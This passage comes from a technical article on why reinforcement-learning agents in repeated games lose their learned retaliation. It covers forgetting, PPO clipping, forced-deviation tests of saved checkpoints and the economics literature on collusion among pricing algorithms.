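They also varied z with the apple 30 steps away, and smaller values led to more forgetting. They explain that a small z makes the trained policy rely on the bias, which affects both legs equally. The carry-over formula, κ = (1 − z²)/(1 + z²), gives the same ordering. κ is zero at z = 1, 0.6 at z = 0.5, and close to 1 for very small z.

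In a network with hidden layers, a good input code may not prevent overwriting, because different situations still share weights in the layers after it. Separate outputs for different situations may not prevent it either. In the same paper's robot experiments, described below, each stage of the task had its own output layer, and the agents still forgot the later stages.

### Clipping and entropy bonuses

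Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how far the policy moves in each round of training. For each sampled situation and action, it computes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one. It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the estimated advantage of the action and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good action's ratio passes the upper limit, or a bad action's ratio passes the lower one, that sample no longer pushes the policy any further. As *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) describes it, the limit applies at sampled states. If no punishment state is in the batch, no term in the objective contains q.

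The worked example shows that the limit may achieve little. If one round of training raises w₀ from 4 to 6, the probability of cooperating after cooperation rises from 0.982 to 0.998, a ratio of 1.016. Because a probability can't exceed 1, that ratio could never exceed 1.018, so an upper limit of 1.1 would never take effect. Yet the same round makes forgiving a defection 6.6 times as likely.

Clipping limits how far the agent's own accidental defections can push the policy in each round. With ε = 0.1, such a sample has no further effect once the probability of defecting has fallen by 10%. But the next round measures ratios from the new policy, so the limit resets. If every round stopped exactly at this limit, w₀ would go from 4 to 8 in about 38 rounds.

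Even when a rare punishment state gets into the batch, clipping may reduce its influence. PPO usually passes over each batch several times. *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* argues that samples with small advantages then tend to receive more updates than samples with large ones, because updates from large advantages are more likely to be clipped. In a cooperating run, a surprising defection could easily produce one of the larger advantages.

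An entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting randomly, again only in the situations it samples. In the worked example, it pulls w₀ towards zero after cooperative rounds, which indirectly restrains q. With a bonus weight of β, this pull balances the advantage of cooperating when w₀ equals that advantage divided by β. For an advantage of 1 and β = 0.001, that happens at w₀ = 1,000, far too late to help. Holding w₀ at 6 would take a β of about 0.17. If the agent samples punishment states, the bonus pushes q towards 0.5 there, which encourages random choices rather than retaliation.

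Wołczyk and colleagues used both safeguards (ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001) when they fine-tuned agents on the video games NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, but the agents still lost earlier skills.

### Agents that relearn the same mistakes

Two papers from 2017 and 2018 study single agents that stop experiencing a disaster once they have learned to avoid it. The agents' networks are small by current standards.

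*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill between positions 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward each turn equals the player's position, so higher positions earn more. Going past either end kills the player and ends the episode. A good policy moves the player to the right when they are below a certain height and to the left when they are above it.

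A deep Q-learner with one hidden layer of 128 units soon found a good policy and stopped dying. With further training, it began always moving right and died periodically. Lipton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole. The learner settled into a constant rate of failure, even though a perfect policy never drops the pole.

They attribute these relapses to forgetting, because the states that the agent avoids become rarer in its training data. In Adventure Seeker, they also blame the shape of the reward. The reward rises with height everywhere on the hill, so a network that extends this pattern past the edge gets the most important case wrong. The game is therefore an extreme case of interference, in which the network learns the opposite of what it needs in the rare situation from the common ones. A retaliator that trains on cooperative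 rounds is in a similar position.

Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often during training, but the resulting learner did no better than the ordinary one. If that result holds generally, training on many punishment transitions wouldn't guarantee that a learner keeps retaliating. They report the result in a single sentence without figures, though, so it's hard to know how much they oversampled or why it failed.

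Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) give better evidence in *Trial without Error* that continued learning causes the relapses. They trained an agent to play Pong and counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. A human overseer, and later a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions, blocked every attempt to go there. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt, larger than anything it could earn in an episode.

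The agent mastered Pong but still attempted a catastrophe about once per 100 episodes. To find out whether this was random exploration or forgetting, Saunders and colleagues switched off the agent's learning, the randomness in its choices, or both. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

| Agent's choices | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
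| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing only the randomness from the agent's choices led it to attempt more catastrophic actions. Setting the learning rate to zero cut the attempts to a quarter, and they stopped entirely only when the agent neither learned nor chose at random. After the learning agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent had to attempt catastrophes periodically to relearn how bad they were.

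The Pong agent already played well and wasn't adapting to a new task, yet ordinary updates were enough to disturb a response that it rarely used. If a cooperating agent's response to defection fluctuates as widely, the agent could retaliate reliably at one checkpoint and hardly at all at another.

### Skills lost before the agent needs them

Wołczyk and colleagues studied agents that start with a useful skill but must learn something else before they can use it. An agent with what they call a "state coverage gap" already behaves well in states far from the start but not in nearby ones, and it forgets how to behave in the distant states while it trains on the nearby ones.

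A two-state example shows how this can trap a learner. The agent starts in the first state. It receives a reward of 1 for moving to the second state or staying there, 0 for staying in the first, and −1 for returning to the first from the second. One parameter, θ, controls both decisions. The agent moves from the first state to the second with probability θ and stays in the second with probability 2|θ − 0.5|.

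At θ = 0 the agent never reaches the second state, though it would stay there forever if it did. At θ = 1 it goes there at once and stays, which is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. Training increases θ from 0, which lowers the probability of staying. The agent gets stuck at θ = 0.11, where it stays with probability 0.78 and the policy is worth only 2.22. Any further small increase in θ would lose more value in the second state than it gained in the first.

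In the robot experiments, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. Wołczyk and colleagues took an agent that always succeeded on the last two tasks and trained it on the whole sequence, using at least 20 random seeds per experiment. While the agent was learning the first two tasks, its success on the last two collapsed.

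The network forgot the final task unevenly at first. After 100,000 steps, it still gave high probability to some of the right actions but no longer completed the task. By 500,000 steps, the probabilities had collapsed along all the demonstrated paths. The agent later relearned the task slowly and arrived at a different solution.

One of their variations supports the idea that a lack of visits caused the loss. When they put the two familiar tasks at the start of the sequence, so that the agent practised them from the beginning, it didn't forget them. They found no clear relation between network size and forgetting in networks with two to four layers of 256 to 1,024 units each, although they didn't test models with more than a billion parameters.

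They also measured how the similarity between two situations affects forgetting. In another robot sequence, the unfamiliar stages were copies of the familiar tasks with every observation shifted by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 or more caused a complete loss. Close similarity did no harm here because nearly the same actions worked in both versions, but it would harm a retaliator, which needs opposite actions in two situations that may look almost alike.

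A similar loss occurred in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent first trained on the game from Room 7 onwards and then had to play from the first room. It took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again, and by then its success rate there had dropped considerably. The rate improved from then on but never returned to its original level.

The largest drop came in NetHack, a dungeon game. The starting agent had learned by imitating a strong hand-written program and scored 5,218 points. After fine-tuning it scored 647, while an agent trained from scratch scored 776. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original policy, the score rose to 10,588, which suggests that forgetting had caused much of the drop.

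Still, NetHack is a less direct parallel than the robot tasks. The starting agent was an imperfect copy of its teacher and rarely left the first level, a problem Wołczyk and colleagues call an "imperfect cloning gap". The fine-tuned agent also rarely left the first level, so its final score can't show how much skill it had lost on the levels below.

### How far the analogy goes

In the single-agent experiments, the forgotten behaviour was usually the one that earned the most reward. The Pong agent was penalised every time it attempted a catastrophe, and the robot couldn't finish its sequence without the tasks it had forgotten. Retaliation may not earn the most reward. Defecting on a permanent defector saves the agent c each round, but defecting on a partner that slipped once and otherwise reciprocates can lose the agent more in future cooperation than it saves. An agent may then become more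 forgiving because forgiveness earns more, in which case meeting defectors again would not bring its retaliation back.

In NetHack, for example, one branch of the dungeon contains a puzzle, Sokoban, that gives no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. The fine-tuned agent lost the ability to solve it. Wołczyk and colleagues weren't surprised, since other strategies gave more reward in the short term. They leave open how to distinguish behaviour that an agent should forget from behaviour it should keep.

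The learning signals also differ in strength. The robot and the Montezuma agent were learning unfamiliar tasks, so they had large errors to correct and their weights changed a lot. Two agents that already cooperate almost all the time receive much weaker signals, as the shrinking p(1 − p) in the worked example shows. The fine-tuning experiments are therefore a poor guide to how fast agents forget during stable cooperation.

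On the other hand, forgetting affects a single agent's reward sooner. A Pong agent that has forgotten the penalty soon moves its paddle towards the bottom of the screen and receives the penalty again. A cooperating agent that would no longer retaliate loses nothing until its partner defects, so its response to defection can drift for much longer before the change affects its reward.

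## Test saved checkpoints for retaliation

A forced-deviation test can reveal a loss of retaliation before another agent exploits it. The tester makes one agent defect on a cooperating partner and records how the partner responds. Repeating the test on checkpoints saved at different stages of training shows whether the response has changed.

### The basic procedure

1. Save checkpoints of both agents at regular intervals, starting before they cooperate. The early ones matter most, because the agents may retaliate only for a short part of the run.
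2. Load a pair and freeze it, so that the weights don't change and nothing new enters the replay buffer. If the agents explore ε-greedily, set ε to zero, so that random moves don't count as retaliation or forgiveness. Agents that sample actions from their policy should keep sampling, because the test measures those probabilities.
3. Let the pair play until both agents have cooperated for, say, 20 rounds in a row. Then replace one agent's next move with a defection.
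4. Record both agents' moves for the next 10 to 20 rounds. The share of trials in which the partner cooperates in the first of these rounds is the estimate of q.
5. Run as many trials without the forced defection, and use them to estimate p.
6. Swap the agents' roles and repeat the test at every checkpoint. Plot r = p − q against training time, with the cooperation rate beside it.

The warning sign is a cooperation rate that stays flat while r falls.

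If an agent remembers only the last round and its network outputs probabilities, the tester can feed it each of the four possible outcomes of that round and read off p and q exactly. Agents with a longer memory need the full test. Their response may depend on how long the cooperation lasted, so it helps to vary the number of cooperative rounds before the defection.

The later rounds show how long retaliation lasts, but they depend on what the deviator does next. The tester should therefore make the deviator keep defecting in some trials and cooperate again at once in others. An agent that retaliates once and then goes back to cooperating would have a low q in the basic test, but a permanent defector would lose very little against it.

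### How many forced defections to run

With b = 2, c = 1 and p near 1, a rise in q from 0.3 to 0.5 takes an agent from clear deterrence to the deterrence threshold. To tell these two values apart, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

forced defections. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 0.3 and 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 per checkpoint. A 90% chance of detection takes about 120. Telling 0.45 from 0.55 takes about 390, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials.

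The table shows what 100 trials of each kind might give at two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | r | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 99 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Late | 99 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.59 |

These figures use Wilson score intervals, which remain reliable for proportions near 0 or 1. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) uses them for the share of runs that learn a collusive strategy. To find the lower limit for r, we square the distance from p down to its lower limit and the distance from q up to its upper limit, add the squares, and subtract the square root of the sum from r. For the upper limit, we use the distances from p up to its upper limit and from q down to its lower limit, and add the square root to r.

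In this example, q has risen by between 0.06 and 0.33. But the late interval for r includes the threshold of 0.5, so the data don't show whether the agent still deters defection. More trials at the late checkpoint would help settle that.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A deterministic agent with one round of memory gives the same response every time, so its q at that checkpoint is 0 or 1, and 90 trials provide no more information than one. Measuring how often a training method loses retaliation requires multiple training runs, because more trials on one run don't show how other runs would turn out. It would take about 90 runs per method to tell a 30% loss rate from a 50% one.

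### What counts as a loss

A tester can claim that an agent has forgotten retaliation only if an earlier checkpoint passed the same test. A checkpoint can reasonably count as passing if the whole interval for r lies above the deterrence threshold. If no checkpoint passed, the agent may never have learned to retaliate.

Picking one checkpoint from many by its test result can make retaliation appear to have declined when it hasn't. Suppose q stays at 0.5 throughout a run and the tester runs 100 trials at each of 50 checkpoints. The lowest estimate will probably be near 0.39 by chance. The tester should repeat the test on the chosen checkpoint with fresh trials and use only those trials in the comparison.

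It's also worth testing several neighbouring checkpoints. If retaliation fluctuates as the Pong agent's behaviour did, comparing only two widely spaced checkpoints could make a temporary dip look like a permanent loss.

### Drop and return in pricing games

Economists use forced deviations to test whether pricing algorithms collude. In the usual set-up, two firms repeatedly choose prices, and a high price counts as cooperation. A firm that undercuts its rival gains customers at once but may provoke a price war.

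In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 pairs of tabular Q-learners in this game. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so its table had 3,375 entries covering 225 situations. The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers then made one agent undercut the other for a single round, at the price that maximised its immediate profit, and let both agents follow their learned strategies afterwards.

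When one agent undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that undercut lost more than it gained. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish deviations and then forgive them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 frozen pairs and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned in 1,006 (98.2%). The undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. After further tests on the same pairs, they concluded that the pattern doesn't establish deterrence.

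A return to mutual cooperation after a forced defection is poor evidence of retaliation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two always-cooperate players would pass a test that looked for this return, because they go back to cooperating immediately, although neither retaliates. Two tit-for-tat players always retaliate (r = 1), but they would fail the test because they take turns defecting forever.

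Testing only one of the two agents can also mislead. Den Boer and colleagues construct a pair of strategies for a game with two prices. When the first firm undercuts, the second retaliates, both charge the low price for one round, and cooperation resumes. The first firm loses money by undercutting if δ exceeds about 0.27. But the first firm keeps charging the high price if the second undercuts, so the second could undercut forever without retaliation. Swapping the roles, as in step 6, would reveal this.

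They also recommend testing permanent price cuts and rises as well as single-round cuts, and point out that averages can hide differences between runs. In a repeated game, a mean r of 0.5 could come from ten agents at the threshold, or from five that retaliate perfectly and five that never do, so the tester should plot r separately for each run.

### Check what the agent is responding to

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should benefit its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its own price below the usual level, from about 1.78 to about 1.51. Both prices then returned to their usual levels, as they did after an undercut. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already reported that price rises set off price wars.

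Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that this is still genuine collusion. A grim-trigger strategy, which cooperates until any price departs from the agreed one and then punishes forever, would also respond to a price rise. However, they call it puzzling that agents learn this by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule need not distinguish price rises from price cuts, so we can learn little from the result alone about whether undercutting is profitable.

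A neural network that defects whenever its input looks unfamiliar would pass the basic test, but it might stop defecting once the input became familiar. In games with several levels of cooperation, the tester can check for this by forcing a move that is more generous than usual. The prisoner's dilemma has no move more generous than cooperation, so the equivalent check is to force the agent itself to defect on a cooperator and record its next move. If it defects as often after its own deviation as after its partner's, it is responding to the break in cooperation, whoever caused it.

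### Start from every situation and compare with untrained agents

Two frozen agents that always choose their highest-valued action will do the same thing whenever they reach the same situation. Since the pricing game has only 225 situations, every pair of agents must eventually settle into fixed prices or a repeating cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the path from each situation. In 914 pairs (89.3%), every path ended in the same fixed prices or cycle, called an attractor. These pairs would return to their attractor after any disturbance to prices.

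Calvano and colleagues reported a similar figure in 2020, with 92% of their pairs returning from every possible situation. They considered this a strength, since agents that explore need to recover from accidents. They also noted that after a small undercut, both agents cut their prices further before returning, and they thought a purely mechanical return would not explain this. But a mechanical return need not be smooth when agents use a lookup table, because the entry for a slightly lower price can contain any response. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso mapped the learned responses, they found no regular pattern away from the usual prices.

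A single attractor doesn't rule out deterrence either. Two Pavlov players return to mutual cooperation from all four situations in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can still deter defection. Starting from every situation lets a tester judge how informative a return to cooperation is. If every path leads back to cooperation, the return after a forced defection was inevitable, and only the payoffs along the path can show whether defection is deterred.

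Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested 1,024 pairs with random tables to see how much of the pattern came from training. Prices returned exactly to their old level in 70.4% of trials with random pairs, compared with 99.2% with trained pairs. The random pairs took 14.1 rounds on average and the trained pairs 5.1. Training therefore made returns faster and more reliable, but prices usually returned without it.

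Chance also produces convincing results in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each follow a randomly chosen deterministic rule based on the last round, except that both cooperate after mutual cooperation. After a forced defection, the partner retaliates half the time. In about 16% of pairs, the partner retaliates and the pair later returns to cooperation. An untrained network won't behave exactly like a randomly chosen rule, so the tester should run the whole procedure on freshly initialised agents from several random seeds.

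Hand-written strategies with known scores are a useful check on the test itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player should score r = 1 and an always-cooperate player should score 0. If they don't, the test code has a bug. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies by hand in the same kind of table that their learners used. One punished for as long as the rival undercut, and the other punished forever. Both worked as intended, which showed that the table was large enough to hold a punishment rule.

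### Change the partner

An agent may respond sensibly only to the partner it trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) matched frozen pricing agents with partners from other training runs, and collusion broke down. They attribute this to each agent overfitting to its training partner's strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with 2,000 random matches. Their price index, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level, averaged 0.669 for the original pairs and 0.134 for the new ones, a fall of 80%. When they matched agents that had settled on the same price, the index still averaged only 0.138.

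Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar experiment in 2020 but let the agents continue learning. Profits started at 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, fell to about 20%, and then recovered quickly. The agents settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time. If a tester leaves learning on, the agents may therefore learn to retaliate during the test itself.

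An agent's cooperation with a new partner doesn't show that it would retaliate against that partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion could survive a change of partner if each agent saw only its own last price, and so couldn't respond directly to its rival's. Testers should therefore record r against each new partner as well as the cooperation rate.

Scripted partners stay the same at every checkpoint. If both agents in a saved pair have changed, either could have caused a different outcome. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested each agent against nine scripted opponents, including a grim-trigger player, and found that the starting price mattered. From a random starting price, the grim-trigger player treats the first price as a deviation and punishes from the beginning, so the agent never sees it cooperate. From a cooperative starting price, 77% of agents undercut the grim-trigger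 player within four rounds and never cooperated with it again. A scripted partner in the prisoner's dilemma should also begin with a stretch of cooperation.

### Look for the best deviation

A forced defection lasts one round, and then the deviator goes back to its learned strategy. A longer plan might exploit the agent more profitably. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each frozen agent. These plans raised the deviator's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing the best response to their partner. In their view, high prices survived because the agents never tried the deviations that would have been profitable.

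In the prisoner's dilemma, the basic test can suggest strong deterrence even when the partner would do better by always defecting. This happens if b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the tested agent plays Pavlov, and its partner plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating forever is worth 5 to the partner. If the tester forces the partner to defect once, its total drops to about 2.5, because its return to tit-for-tat leads the pair into a cycle with low payoffs. But a partner that defects in every round earns 2 and 0 alternately, which is worth about 5.6.

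To find the best plan against an agent with one round of memory, the tester can treat the agent as a fixed part of the environment and solve

V(s) = the larger, over the partner's two moves, of [expected payoff this round + δ × expected V(next situation)]

for the four situations s. Starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the answer. The agent deters defection if the best plan from mutual cooperation is to keep cooperating. Where p and q come from a limited number of trials, it makes sense to repeat the calculation at both ends of their intervals.

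Agents with long memories can face too many situations to test this way. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes keeping the opponent's strategy fixed and training a new learner against it, and finds that the learner can discover an exploitative plan more complex than a single undercut. A tester can do the same with a frozen checkpoint. The agent is exploitable if the new learner finds a profitable plan, but a failed search is inconclusive because the learner may not have trained for long enough.

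The audit differs most here from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 results. They reported that about half of their pairs played best responses along their usual path, that the average forgone profit was 0.2%, and that even a smart opponent would have little scope to exploit the agents. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the procedure, the 0.2% figure covers a change to one move, after which the agent resumes its own strategy, whereas their own figure covers a plan that keeps deviating. If that reading is right, the two results are compatible.

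### What the audit leaves open

The audit is better evidence that agents never properly learned to retaliate than that they forgot how. Its learners are tabular, so updates at the usual prices couldn't overwrite their responses to other prices. The audit also didn't compare the final agents with earlier checkpoints, so it can't show that any of them once passed the test.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute their results to a "visitation funnel", in which the agents spend more and more time near their usual prices as exploration declines. As a result, table entries for other situations keep their starting values or reflect only a few samples. A finer price grid spreads the same exploration over more entries. Consistent with this explanation, increasing the number of prices from 15 to 200 lowered the price index from 0.64 to 0.23.

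Under Calvano and colleagues' 2020 settings, visits were less sparse than this suggests, but most came too early to help much. Random exploration alone updated each entry about 20 times on average, which reduced the starting value's weight to 3%. Such an update requires both agents to explore in one round and the learner to explore again in the next, so its probability falls with the cube of ε. Half of these updates happened while ε was above 0.79, and 90% before it fell to 0.46. Most of them therefore happened while the rival was still choosing many of its prices at random.

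In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues give a different reason to think that the collusion is genuine. If prices were high only because the agents had failed to find better ones, they should also be high where punishment can't work. But when agents explored at random, those without memory learned to price close to cost, as did those that had memory but put little weight on future profits. Prices rose only as this weight, δ, increased, until profits exceeded 80% of the monopoly level. When the agents instead explored because their starting values were unrealistically high, they kept prices high even without memory, which Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion.

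That is good evidence that memory and concern for the future affect what these agents learn, but the 2023 paper doesn't test whether the final strategies would withstand the best deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete because it works against a single undercut but not against a better-planned deviation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge several limits to their audit. It covers one model of demand, one main price grid and one discount factor, 0.95. Most pairs trained for a fixed 2 million steps with regular resets, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until the strategies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs until their strategies stopped changing, they got the same pattern of results, but the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how far longer training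 would reduce that gain.

The test of all 225 starting points relies on a finite table, so it doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. The other tests do, but the audit didn't run them on any networks. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) finds that learned punishments among deep-learning pricing agents make one-period deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations, though longer deviations might still be profitable.

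## Separate forgetting from other causes of lost retaliation

If an early checkpoint passes the forced-deviation test and a later one fails it, the agent has lost its retaliation, but the test can't show why. Updates during cooperation may have overwritten the response. The agent may also have learned that forgiving pays, or adjusted to a partner whose behaviour has changed. In a population, forgiving agents may have replaced the retaliators. The cause matters because retraining on punishment episodes may restore retaliation in an agent that forgot it, but may only make an agent more forgiving if it forgives because forgiving pays.

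### Why forgiving can pay

The payoff formula for reactive strategies shows when reward pushes an agent towards forgiveness. An agent's long-run payoff is π₁ = bx₂ − cx₁, where x₁ is its own cooperation rate and x₂ is its partner's. Suppose the agent raises its forgiveness q₁ by a small amount Δ.

1. The change matters only after the partner has defected, which is a share 1 − x₂ of rounds. The agent therefore cooperates in an extra Δ(1 − x₂) of rounds.
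2. Each extra act of cooperation makes the partner more likely to cooperate next time, by r₂. The agent reciprocates, which adds r₁r₂ further acts of its own, and so on. The total is 1 + r₁r₂ + (r₁r₂)² + …, or 1/(1 − r₁r₂).
3. Each of these acts costs the agent c and brings it br₂ in return.

Multiplying the three parts and dividing by Δ gives

∂π₁/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂).

Wolfe and Plotkin give the same gradient in terms of p and q. The gradient for reciprocity p₁ is identical except that x₂ replaces 1 − x₂.

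Whether the agent gains by cooperating more often after a defection depends only on the sign of br₂ − c. It gains if the partner's degree of reciprocity, r₂, exceeds c/b. With b = 2, c = 1 and r₂ = 0.9, each unit of cooperation brings a net return of 0.8. A partner that deters defection well therefore also rewards the agent for forgiving, so rare punishment episodes can train the agent to forgive rather than preserve its retaliation.

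For example, suppose both agents have p = 0.99 and q = 0.09. Each defects in 10% of rounds, and the gradient for q₁ is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.42. With p = 0.999 and q = 0.099, r is still 0.9, but each agent defects in only 1% of rounds and the gradient falls to 0.042. The gradient is smaller because punishment states occur in a tenth as many rounds, while the gain from forgiving in any one of them is unchanged.

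Against a reactive partner, always cooperating is a best reply above the threshold and always defecting is a best reply below it, so retaliation is never the only best reply. An agent that keeps cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors must therefore have another reason to do both, such as meeting several kinds of partner.

This result depends on the partner ignoring its own last move. Suppose a Pavlov player has just defected on a cooperating agent. If the agent cooperates again, Pavlov defects again, and the agent loses another c. If the agent defects, Pavlov returns to cooperation. Retaliation is the better response here, and accurate punishment data would strengthen it. Reward therefore probably doesn't explain why two Pavlov players, such as those in the experiments of Bertrand and colleagues, would stop retaliating.

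### A test at the threshold

In the reactive model, the reward for forgiving disappears when the partner's r falls to c/b and becomes a penalty below that. Interference (overwriting by cooperative updates) depends on how the network shares its weights, so it need not stop at c/b. If an agent's forgiveness keeps rising while its partner's r is well below c/b, something other than the current reward is probably raising it. This test is an inference from the model, not an established result.

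The test is more informative when the loss continues past the threshold, c/b, than when it stops there. If the agent's estimates are accurate, interference from policy-gradient updates also stops at c/b, as in the earlier worked example, so a loss that stops there fits both explanations. Interference continues past c/b only if something else drives the updates, such as an outdated estimate of how much reward defecting would lose.

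Reward-driven forgiveness can also rise past the threshold if the agent's estimates are outdated, because an agent that sees few punishment episodes may not learn that forgiving no longer increases its reward. To reduce this problem, the tester can use a scripted partner with r fixed at the threshold and give the agent time and exploration to learn what each response earns. If q then continues to rise steadily, reward is a poor explanation. The formula ignores discounting, so for a learner with discount factor δ, the partner's r should be c/(δb).

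### New evidence about a changed partner

An agent may also stop retaliating because its partner has changed. Early in training, forgiving a defection may have led to another defection. Later, the same partner may defect only by accident and return to cooperation at once, so the agent's old estimate of the value of forgiving is too low.

A Q-learner replaces old evidence quickly. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the previous estimate, so after the agent takes the same action in the same situation n times, the original estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. In the table, the agent's early estimate for forgiving is 2, and each new experience indicates a value of 6. Its estimate for retaliating stays at 4.

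| Visits | Old estimate's weight, α = 0.15 | Estimate for forgiving, α = 0.15 | Old estimate's weight, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 85% | 2.6 | 90% |
| 3 | 61% | 3.5 | 73% |
| 5 | 44% | 4.2 | 59% |
| 10 | 20% | 5.2 | 35% |
| 20 | 4% | 5.8 | 12% |

At a step size of 0.15, about 20% of the old value remains after ten visits. The agent's behaviour changes sooner, at the fifth visit, when the estimate for forgiving passes 4. Before then, a greedy agent forgives only when it explores. If both agents explore at ε = 0.01 and otherwise cooperate, the partner's accidental defection and the agent's accidental forgiveness coincide about once in 40,000 steps. Five such visits take about 200,000 steps, a small part of a run that lasts millions of steps.

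This can happen in a table as easily as in a network, because the updates change the entry for the punishment state itself. It also differs from forgetting as *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines it, which is a loss of information that the learner already had. The paper argues that a good measure of forgetting must not count justified changes of belief.

Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learning can adapt without forgetting. A Bayesian agent could conclude that its partner now reciprocates and still use its knowledge of the partner's earlier behaviour if the defections returned. A Q-table has only one number for each situation and action, so it can't store both the old and the new assessment of the partner. Even when new evidence justifies more forgiveness, a Q-learner may have to relearn retaliation from scratch.

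### Replacement in a population

A population can lose retaliation even if no training update changes an agent's response. Suppose eight of ten agents have q = 0.1 and the other two always cooperate, so the average q is 0.28. If three retaliators then copy the unconditional cooperators, the average rises to 0.55. A plot of the average would look like gradual forgetting, although imitation caused the change.

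This replacement can occur in models of evolution by imitation and in training methods that copy the weights of high-scoring agents over those of low-scoring ones. The log should record every copy and each agent's r separately. A direct test is to rerun training from an early checkpoint with copying switched off. If retaliation then survives, replacement caused the loss, either directly or by changing the partners that the remaining agents met.

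### Comparisons from the same checkpoint

To separate the other causes, the tester can switch off copying, return to a checkpoint that still retaliates, and resume training from it under different conditions. Each condition needs several random seeds. One set of runs should continue with no other change, because the comparisons are informative only if those runs lose retaliation again.

Setting the learning rate to zero, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Pong agent, stops every cause that works through learning. If r still falls, the tester should look for changes outside the weight updates. For example, many programs rescale an agent's inputs by a running average, which may keep changing after learning stops.

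In the frozen-partner condition, the agent trains against a fixed copy of its partner from the starting checkpoint. It has no new partner behaviour to adapt to, so if retaliation was lost through such adaptation when the partner was learning, it should survive here. Interference and reward pressure can both continue, and the reward pressure won't weaken as the agent becomes more forgiving, because the partner's r stays the same.

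One test **skips every update that starts in a punishment state**, though the agent still experiences defections. If r keeps falling, updates from other states must be changing the response. If r holds, the skipped updates probably caused the decline. If r falls faster than in the unchanged runs, learning from punishment episodes had been slowing the decline.

The tester can run this comparison by replaying the original log without the punishment updates, or by letting the agent keep playing and collect new data. Replaying the log isolates the direct effect of the missing updates, while the live run also includes any change in how often the agents defect afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that the two methods measure different effects when a learner influences its own future data, and that a replayed log can't in general recover the result of the live run.

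Another method takes less compute because it estimates the effect of each training record without retraining. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) traces how records affect the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen situation. A tester could choose "defect after my partner's defection" and add up the effects of cooperative and punishment records separately. The framework covers one round of training at a time, so it could miss a slow drift. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea to several rounds by estimating how training would have gone without a given record.

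If the agent remembers only the last round, the tester can make a tabular twin by copying the network's outputs for all four situations into a table and continuing training from there. This should remove interference, but reward pressure and new evidence should still affect the twin if it gets as many punishment episodes as the network. It's better to compare the two after equal numbers of visits than equal numbers of steps, because a table and a network learn at different speeds.

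Bertrand and colleagues chose the tabular learner's starting values but pretrained the neural network for 500 iterations against a random opponent, so the two learners aren't closely matched.

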